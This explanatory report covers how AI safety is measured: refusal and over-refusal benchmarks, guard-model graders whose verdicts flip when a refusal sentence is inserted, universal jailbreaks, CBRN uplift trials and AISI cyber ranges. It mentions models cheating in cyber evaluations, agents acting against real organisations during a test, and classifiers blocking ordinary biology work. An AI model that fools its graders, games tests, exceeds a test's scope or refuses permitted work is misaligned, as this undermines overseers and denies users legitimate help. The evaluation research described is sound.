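Among the 26 models in the 2025 paper, risk scores ranged from 14.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.1 for DeepSeek-R1. In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.6 on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds the private prompts. The margins of error are between 1.4 and 1.9 points, so the order of these three means little. The lowest score was 5.8 and Astra came sixteenth, so the most capable models are not the ones with the lowest risk scores.

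Knight and colleagues also calculated a score for an attacker who sends each prompt to every model and keeps the most harmful answer. The score was 89.0, higher than for any single model. One company's good safeguards therefore protect the public less than its own score suggests, as long as a determined person can use another company's model.

SoSBench reports the share of answers that violate a written policy. Jiang and colleagues found rates of 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, 20.4% for GPT-5, 50.3% for GPT-4.1 and 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 can score zero, the best possible score, on AdvBench, an older set of simpler requests, so doing well on a familiar test may be a poor guide to performance on a more technical one. GPT-5's rate varied from 10.8% in biology to 41.8% in pharmacology, where many requests concern controlled drugs, so its overall rate is a poor estimate of how often it would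 help with a weapon. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

AILuminate grades systems on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system has received an Excellent for safety and that three received Very Good, which means they did somewhat better than a reference system. Because the grade is relative to that system, a buyer can't convert it into a failure rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons had tested 39 models this way and withheld their names, so the results describe the industry but don't help a buyer choose a product.

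In 2024, the designers of MLCommons' first safety benchmark worried that people would misread it, so they listed the problems that could create a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of that list. According to its account of AILuminate, more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing the problems, and many more problems were found in the following months.

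### Why a refusal score needs a partner

SoSBench has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, as it would on the Japanese government's test item. A refusal score is informative only alongside the same model's score on harmless requests.

XSTest, the first test set devoted to over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A typical question of this kind is how to kill a Python thread, which is a programming task. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) summarises OR-Bench's main result as a tendency, across 32 models, for the safer ones to refuse more harmless requests. XSTest and OR-Bench mostly cover everyday misunderstandings and do little to measure how models treat scientists whose work really is close to something dangerous.

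FORTRESS pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, and the pairs change the ranking considerably.

| Model, 2025 results | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. Many users would prefer o1, which had a somewhat higher risk score and refused a quarter as many. The harmless prompts are fairly easy, so a model that answers them may still refuse a virologist's legitimate questions. One harmless prompt asks for an account of a famous robbery, while its harmful counterpart asks how thieves could repeat the crime against modern security.

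The leaderboard has a more serious flaw in how it treats blocks by filters outside the model. Scale AI gives a blocked harmful prompt a risk score of zero but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A service whose filter blocked everything would therefore get a perfect score of zero on both measures. This mattered less when models did most of the refusing themselves, but the large providers now rely heavily on classifiers, so the over-refusal score can miss much of the over-refusal users experience.

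Biologists have built tests that are closer to real research. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 groups of three prompts. Each group poses the same protein-design task for an ordinary human protein, for a protein from a dangerous microbe, and for one from a regulated pathogen or toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the identical prompts ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. To separate good judgment from general caution, they used a measure called Youden's J:

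J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

J is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of risky requests and 90% of harmless ones has a J of 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 2% has a J of 0.78. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at refusing the riskiest requests.

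J is only as reliable as the division of prompts into risky and harmless. One of the "risky" prompts in RefusalBench asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is roughly what an antidote does. Refusing might be prudent when the user is anonymous but unreasonable when a hospital laboratory is asking. Weidener and colleagues also found that half of the models they checked for partial answers often gave them, with caveats, on the riskiest prompts. Counting only refusals misses these answers, which may be the best ones available.

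*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that were given data files to analyse. It compared refusal rates on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks in which analysing the data would reveal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

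The two rates rose and fell together closely (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the systems were reacting to alarming vocabulary and not to the biology. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. The experts deliberately made the comparison hard on filters by avoiding suspicious words in the hazardous tasks. They also concede that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe. Even so, a filter that blocks 40% of routine tasks and misses most of the hazardous ones works poorly for this kind of user.

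SecureBio's test set, BioTIER, has 398 requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse when they come from the general public, and 144 that it thinks a model should answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 64.6% of the first group and did only slightly worse than other models on the second. Its refusal rate on the first group was the second highest of 13 models, so Beam and the 11 models below it each answered more than a third of those requests.

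### When the grader is wrong

Automated graders agree with people fairly well. In FORTRESS, the three judges and the human reviewers gave the same label 89% of the time, with slightly better agreement on terrorism than on CBRN. That sounds high, but when a model rarely fails, false alarms can outnumber real failures, just as they do among classifier flags:

measured failure rate = true rate × share of failures the grader catches + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

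Suppose a grader catches 94% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of a model's answers are harmful, the measured rate of harmful answers is 49.5%, which is nearly right. If 1% are harmful, the measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the flagged answers are the grader's mistakes. A model with twice as many harmful answers would have a measured rate of only 6.8%. When a model rarely gives harmful answers, somebody has to read the flagged ones to separate real failures from grading errors.

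Models used as graders have their own safeguards, which can stop them from grading some answers. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), the Korean extension of FORTRESS, compared 24 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate but refused so often that it graded only 77% of the items. If a judge refuses mainly when an answer is very dangerous, the score leaves out the worst failures. Lee and colleagues chose a panel of three models that graded every item. SoSBench has a different weakness, because GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as those of other models. Weidener and colleagues avoided this by never letting a model grade answers from its own developer's models.

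In August 2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe* reported a less obvious error in guard models, the classifiers that developers use both to filter answers and to grade tests. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) suspected that these models had learned to treat the language of refusal as proof of safety. To test this on nine models, they took 282 harmful answers from one test set and 394 from another and inserted one sentence declining the request at the start, middle or end, leaving the harmful text unchanged. For comparison, they also inserted neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France.

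They tried three refusal sentences on each answer and counted a flip if any one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. The table gives the flip rates for the 282 answers when the sentence came at the start.

| Guard model | Verdicts flipped | Refusals in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | Always labelled harmless |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | Almost always labelled harmless |
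| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | Almost always labelled harmless |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | Not disclosed |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | Not disclosed |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | Mixed with many other kinds of safe answer |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | Mixed with many other kinds of safe answer |

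WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful answers before any sentence was added. Its verdict stayed the same across all three refusal sentences in only about 30% of cases. Neutral sentences flipped 0.7% of its verdicts, so the meaning of the added sentence mattered, not just its presence. When a refusal sentence was added to the end of answers from the other test set, WildGuard's flip rate reached 59.4%. By contrast, the two Nemotron guards' verdicts flipped about as often with neutral sentences as with refusals.

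The training data is a likely cause. WildGuard's contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "harmless", so these examples don't teach a guard that a reply can refuse and still do harm. The problem looks fixable, since Feng and colleagues cut the average flip rate from 16.4% to 3.4% by switching off a small number of components inside seven of the guards, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered answers.

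These flip rates don't show how inaccurate published safety scores are, because the researchers inserted the sentences themselves and didn't measure how often real models write such answers. But safe-completion training encourages partial refusals, which need the closest reading, and a grader with this weakness will tend to miss harm in them. Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to select prompts for SoSBench, but not for the final scores. MLCommons considered Llama Guard and WildGuard as starting points for AILuminate's grader, but the final design is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has the same fault. FORTRESS may be less exposed because its judges check for specific content, but nobody has published this test on them. It would be easy to run by adding a refusal to answers already known to be harmful and grading them again.

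### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to any of 500 prompts, and the grader makes no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely may get through 500 prompts by luck. If the failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^500. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

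(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If a model passes every prompt in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. For the 87 terrorism prompts in FORTRESS, that limit is about 3.4%. AnswerCarefully has six evaluation questions in each of its 56 subcategories, and the exact limit for six safe answers out of six is 39%. A tester would need about 30,000 prompts, with no failures, to lower the limit to 0.01%.

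A rate of 0.6% sounds negligible, but an attacker can try more than once. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

So a model with a perfect score on 500 prompts could still be more likely than not to fail at least once against someone who spends an afternoon making repeated attempts. As in the earlier example of 100 jailbreak attempts, the exact probability would depend on account monitoring and on whether the attempts are independent.

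The calculation for 500 prompts is also optimistic. Many sets contain variations on the same idea, so 500 prompts may provide only as much evidence as 100 unrelated ones, which would raise the limit to about 3%. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. A set of prompts from 2025 can't bound the failure rate against an attack invented in 2027, so developers also pay expert red teams.

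### Languages, leaks and secret questions

Most of these tests are in English. MLCommons offers AILuminate in English and French and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. Earlier studies often found that translating a harmful request made models more likely to comply, so an English score might overstate how often a model refuses such requests in other languages.

Lee and colleagues, at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, had people translate prompts into Korean and also replace American places and institutions with Korean ones. Across 14 models, risk scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, but some of this apparent safety was over-refusal. Models with closed weights refused 7.0% of harmless prompts in English, 11.3% in Korean translation, and 14.7% when the setting was Korean too.

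Red-teamers had also refined many of the original attacks on American models in English, and their tricks may not work in translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked for the harmful content directly, the five open-weight models complied more often in Korean than in English, by 6 percentage points on average, while the closed models still complied less often. A developer can't infer a model's safety in one language from its score in another, and also needs to check the grader in each language. The panel of judges that agreed best with people on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 on those prompts but 0.75 on the fully Korean versions.

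The prompts in a published test set can also end up in training data, either by accident, when a developer collects text from the internet, or because a developer trains on them to improve its score. A model may then learn to refuse those exact requests without getting better at refusing similar ones. AnswerCarefully is meant for training as well as testing. Sekine reports that a Japanese model trained on it and on synthetic data far surpassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 in a human comparison of safety and usefulness. If the comparison used questions from the same collection, the Japanese model had an advantage that it wouldn't have with real users.

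The usual remedy is to keep some prompts secret. Scale AI keeps about half of FORTRESS private, and MLCommons has spare prompts it can swap into the official AILuminate set. A model that does much better on public prompts than on equally difficult private ones has probably been trained on the public ones. MLCommons also keeps its grader secret, because a developer with a copy could use it as an output filter and block every answer it would mark down. The system would then get a perfect score while still giving every harmful answer that the grader fails to detect. The new Japanese benchmark project that Sekine presented likewise plans to publish its training data and keep its evaluation data secret.

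Test developers also keep questions secret for security. A good question about a weapon can reveal which step is difficult, and the marking guide may have to state what a dangerously correct answer would contain. Wintermute and colleagues have therefore published only two of their 107 tasks, and MLCommons doesn't release the attacks in its jailbreak test. Public sets tend to avoid the most sensitive material. FORTRESS uses only unclassified information and acknowledges that its red-teamers lack the specialised knowledge of real attackers. Published scores are therefore more informative about moderately dangerous requests than about the few that could contribute to a catastrophe.

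Keeping a test set secret makes its mistakes harder to find. A biologist can look through a public set and point out that a question labelled harmful is covered in a standard textbook, or that the grader marked a useless answer as dangerous. If the set is secret, outsiders have to trust the organisation that runs it. MLCommons acknowledges that the grader for its jailbreak test has error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

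## Red-team tests, and tests with safeguards switched off

Expert red teams attack a working system in whatever way they think might succeed. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, they can adapt when the model refuses. Their results give an estimate of the effort needed to defeat the system's safeguards, but not of the harm someone could do afterwards. Developers and government institutes therefore also run tests with safeguards switched off, to measure what the model can do or how much it helps people.

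A judgement of risk needs both results. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful project, and 1% would succeed with the internet alone but 5% with an unblocked model. The model's uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than without it, is then four percentage points. If one person in ten can get past the safeguards, the model adds four successes:

extra successes = people attempting × share who defeat the safeguards × uplift = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 4

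Without safeguards it would add 40. If the unblocked model gave no uplift, it would add none, however weak its safeguards. The formula is too simple because it treats everyone who gets past the safeguards as average. People who can invent a jailbreak may be more capable in general and need the model less, but a novice can copy a jailbreak that someone else has published.

Some people never face the full safeguards, including users of altered open-weight models, trusted customers, and anyone who has stolen a commercial model's parameters. Tests with safeguards off give a more realistic picture of what these people could get from a model. Developers also need these tests to decide how strong the safeguards should be, because a model that refuses a task during a capability test can appear unable to do it.

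### How a red-team test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the safeguards of leading companies' systems by posing as an attacker and trying to get answers that break the companies' own policies. Bounty programmes pay outsiders for successful jailbreaks, and Anthropic used one to test its classifiers.

The organisers start with a list of target questions that the system should refuse. A tester might get an answer to a single question through a lucky choice of words, so organisers use several and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across the list. The list should include the hard steps of a harmful project, since a jailbreak that gets only textbook answers is of little use to an attacker. Including those steps is awkward for a bounty programme, which has to show its questions to the people it invites.

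The result of a red-team test depends as much on the testers' time and access as on the questions they ask. A tester with an ordinary customer account may lose it after a few suspicious requests, while one whose account is protected from bans can make thousands of attempts. Some testers can also see whether a classifier or the model itself stopped them. Generous access helps the developer find more weaknesses quickly, but the hours recorded may understate the effort an outsider would need, so a figure such as "seven hours" means little without a description of the access.

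Testers have to decide how good an answer must be to count as a successful attack. Anthropic's bounty programme counted answers with at least half the detail of those from a model without safeguards. AISI looks for attacks that reliably extract forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. Both standards require a comparison with a model without safeguards, so tests with safeguards on partly depend on tests with them switched off.

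After the developer fixes a weakness, testers retry the original attack and variations on it, because the fix may block only the exact wording they reported. OpenAI also uses regression testing, in which it runs jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against a new model, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. This can show that an old weakness has returned, but testers need new attacks to find new weaknesses.

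### Expert hours and what they measure

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, which took an expert 10 minutes for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. AISI credits such progress to extra layers of safeguards, including refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

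The improvement is real, but the two times measure somewhat different things. The expert testing the earlier system found and used a weakness that was already public, while the expert testing the later one had to develop a new attack. If somebody published that attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the company repaired the weakness. The comparison also covers only two systems, so it is not grounds for expecting a fortyfold gain every six months.

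Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak systems on other subjects, and some harmful requests got direct answers without a jailbreak. A system that resists an expert for seven hours on biology may therefore not do the same on terrorism. Resistance also varied widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

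More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so one score accounted for about 10% of the variation in the other). It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the hours an expert needs to break a system a less dependable measure, because an attacker who can automate the work needs computing time and access more than skill. Developers can still make automation harder by limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts, so a test should record both how many queries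 an attack used and how long it took.

A system may still be vulnerable after a red team finds nothing, just as it may still make errors after a perfect score on a test set. If successful attacks occur at random at a steady rate, the upper 95% limit on that rate is about 3 divided by the hours spent without a success. Anthropic's red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on its latest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which puts the limit at about one success per 579 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent another 2,000 hours would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. The true rate could be far lower, though it may rise as attackers share what they find.

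Safeguards that experts can eventually defeat may still give defenders time. AISI calls the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply an "adaptation buffer". Open-weight models limit how long this period lasts. In 2026, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If an equally capable open model appears six months after a closed one, the closed model's safeguards can delay the capability's spread by only about six months, however many hours they take to break. But AISI cautioned that its test results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in cyber capability.

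### A threshold for CBRN uplift

Several companies' safety frameworks restrict the release of models that would give substantial help to somebody planning a CBRN attack, but they include much less detail on how to decide whether a model would do so. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights proposed criteria for this decision in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested the criteria in one of the largest studies of its kind, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans and 67 experts graded them.

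The study measured what people could do with a pre-release model before Amazon added further protections. Gupta and colleagues don't specify which safeguards, if any, were active. If the model refused some requests, the results understate what people could do with a version that refused nothing.

Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological domains had completed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. The researchers reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on technical instructions, and that experts would need little help. The nuclear domain required no coursework because its scenario involved obtaining and smuggling material, which no ordinary course teaches. Each participant received a scenario with a fixed budget and wrote a plan under one of three arrangements.

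| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Model from the start | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the plan with the model |

This allowed two comparisons. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written from scratch with and without the model. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans from the first day to the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of that improvement could have come from the four extra hours of work.

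At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism, crime or security operations graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. To count as "material", uplift had to appear in both comparisons. The difference on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and it had to be at least 10% of that measure's range (ten percentage points on a measure scored from 0% to 100%).

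Gupta and colleagues added criteria for the quality and reliability of the help. Experts had to rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and over 70% of the model-assisted plans had to involve interactive technical instruction. The plans' estimated chances of success also had to exceed a threshold taken from real plots in the same domain. The model passed the test for interactive instruction in every domain. The table gives the other results, with the thresholds for success in brackets.

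| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The chemical results show why expert-level output is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. Experts rated 69% of the instruction highly, but access to the model did not materially improve the plans. Participants may have found much of the same information online or not known how to use the better advice. Only the radiological domain met every criterion, but the written results describe a gain in technical scores only for plans written from scratch, so the evidence for uplift in revised plans is less clear. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the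 model from the start a 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for revised plans.

The "No" for material uplift in biology is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The generative comparison had 49 people with the model and 90 without it. By a standard calculation, groups of that size give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and the correction for multiple measures lowers that chance.

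The reliability thresholds are also hard to compare between domains. The chemical threshold is high because 214 of 387 known chemical plots got as far as using an agent, while the radiological one is based on 3 plots out of 42. A chemical plan with an 11% chance of delivery fails the chemical threshold but would meet the radiological one. This criterion also covers only plans written with the model's help, so meeting it doesn't show that the model caused the success. Material uplift is the more useful result because it requires a comparison with people who lacked the model.

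The graders also disagreed. For biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is defensible because a plan fails if either its science or its execution fails. If they had averaged the two, biological plans would have exceeded the 4% threshold for mass casualties, although the results would still have shown no material uplift.

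After the tests, Amazon updated its content moderation and trained the model on adversarial examples aimed at the weaknesses it had found. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test, but they give no figures. The retest is good practice that many developers could copy. However, the study does not show how long a red team would need to recover the blocked help, because it measured how much the model helped novices, not the effort needed to defeat its safeguards.

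### From written plans to laboratory work

The graders in the Amazon study had to imagine how each written plan would work in practice, because carrying one out would be unethical. Researchers can get closer to a real test by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same practical skills and counting how many succeed.

Gupta and colleagues list the main human trials, including several by Anthropic and others by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), Arora and colleagues (2026) and Hong and colleagues (2026). AISI has reported its own trial, in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Not all the trials were randomised.

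| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | Written instructions | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) |
| Arora and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per condition | Uplift trial, mainly biology | 2.53 times the score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4 |
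| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory work | A trend in the model's favour, too uncertain to interpret |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant gain on the main measure, a modest one on intermediate steps |

The AISI result is large even at the bottom of its interval. The model group had 4.7 times the odds of success, and because odds are successes divided by failures, its success rate was less than 4.7 times the internet group's. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the model group's rate would be about 54%, with a range of 41% to 66% across the interval. AISI scored the protocols against a rubric and checked the feasibility of selected ones in a laboratory, which makes the scores more credible than an expert's impression alone.

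The small laboratory trials can't settle much. Suppose four out of five people succeeded with a model and one out of five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a fifth of the time. The trial by Hong and colleagues is much better evidence because it was larger, randomised, and registered in advance, so the researchers couldn't choose the most flattering measure afterwards. But even 153 people may be too few if the task is very hard. If 5% of one half succeeded and 10% of the other, that would be about four people against eight, which is compatible with no effect.

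The trials suggest that models help novices much more with written work than with laboratory work. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on AISI's written questions about failed experiments. A novice at a bench still has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The heavier users may have been more persistent, so this association doesn't show how much the model helped.

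Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and later models may give better practical help. Developers therefore shouldn't treat the trial as lasting evidence that the need for laboratory skill will protect the public. The trial does give them good reason not to infer laboratory uplift from a written test, and to repeat laboratory trials as models improve.

The participants also differ from attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They have less time and motivation than someone who has spent months on a plan. But they work in safety, often with equipment provided, while an attacker must acquire materials without attracting attention. In the Amazon study, facilitators helped participants with technical problems and checked that their plans were complete. A real attacker, however, may have accomplices or more training than the study allowed.

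### Breaking into a simulated company

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model carry out an attack. They build a cyber range, a network of real software on isolated computers, and ask the model to break in, so no expert has to guess whether its plan would work. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have now completed a much harder range.

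Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Earlier ranges had a weak path planted for models to find, but this one did not. AISI gave the models network access and the goal of controlling the research systems, but no login details for those systems. It also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

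Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and their cost.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), but even that would be a serious capability at this price. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

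The conditions made the attack easier than it would be against some real companies. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection on its computers but no person or AI responding to alerts. AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An attentive security team might have stopped the models during a run that lasted many hours.

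Other differences could make real companies easier to attack. The range had no careless employees and none of the forgotten old systems found on many company networks. It also had no cloud services, which most companies use and which have different weaknesses and defences. AISI gave the models a limited budget and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The result shows that the models can break into a hardened network without human help, but not how often they would succeed against real companies.

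OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level. A model meets this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely matches the second criterion, and AISI says its results support the rating.

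*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, tested the model on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, called Elite, so Astra's success on one hardened network doesn't mean that it can break into any target.

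Capability tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check what a model did before they count a success. AISI has also found that models achieve more with more computing power, so a model that fails a test with a tight limit might pass if allowed more.

Such tests can also cause harm. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A test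 with fewer restrictions may imitate a real attack better, but it also needs stronger containment.

The range result shows what Astra can do without the full safeguards of its public version. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreak prompts measures how well part of those safeguards works. Neither result measures how much effort a skilled attacker would need to keep the deployed model working through an entire intrusion while classifiers check its steps and the provider monitors the account. Measuring that would require a red-team test on a range like Zero Energy with every safeguard switched on.

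## Legitimate users who are blocked, and access for verified users

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all of biology blocked. When someone asked about a virus or a drug, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic knew before the launch that most of these users would be doing nothing wrong, and expected them to be annoyed.

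### How Fable 5 lost biology and got some of it back

A year earlier, the company had tried to block as little as possible. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it was trying to stop only the most dangerous misuse involving biological weapons, such as misuse that could lead to a pandemic.

By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough. It had become concerned about well-funded groups that wanted help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Anthropic's models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Without being trained for the task, they did better than AI models built specifically for proteins. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

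Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude classifier rather than wait for a more precise one, which it thinks would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. It reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure also covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and it is weak evidence of how often the safeguards interrupted biologists. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, the safeguards could have interrupted every one of those sessions while the overall rate stayed under 5%.

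Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, then retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, help a student revise and give doctors more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

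In August, Anthropic said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, instead gives 85% as the drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the launch version caused 1,000 fallbacks, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on professional research. If only the elementary ones fell by 85%, 320 fallbacks would remain, an overall drop of 68%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions, and under either one a virologist would have noticed little improvement.

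### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's diagram of the classifier sorts biology requests into four groups: harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. The classifier is supposed to block the first two. It also blocks some of the very likely harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A simple calculation shows why a developer might want one. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage done by answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one, blocking does less expected damage when:

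p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

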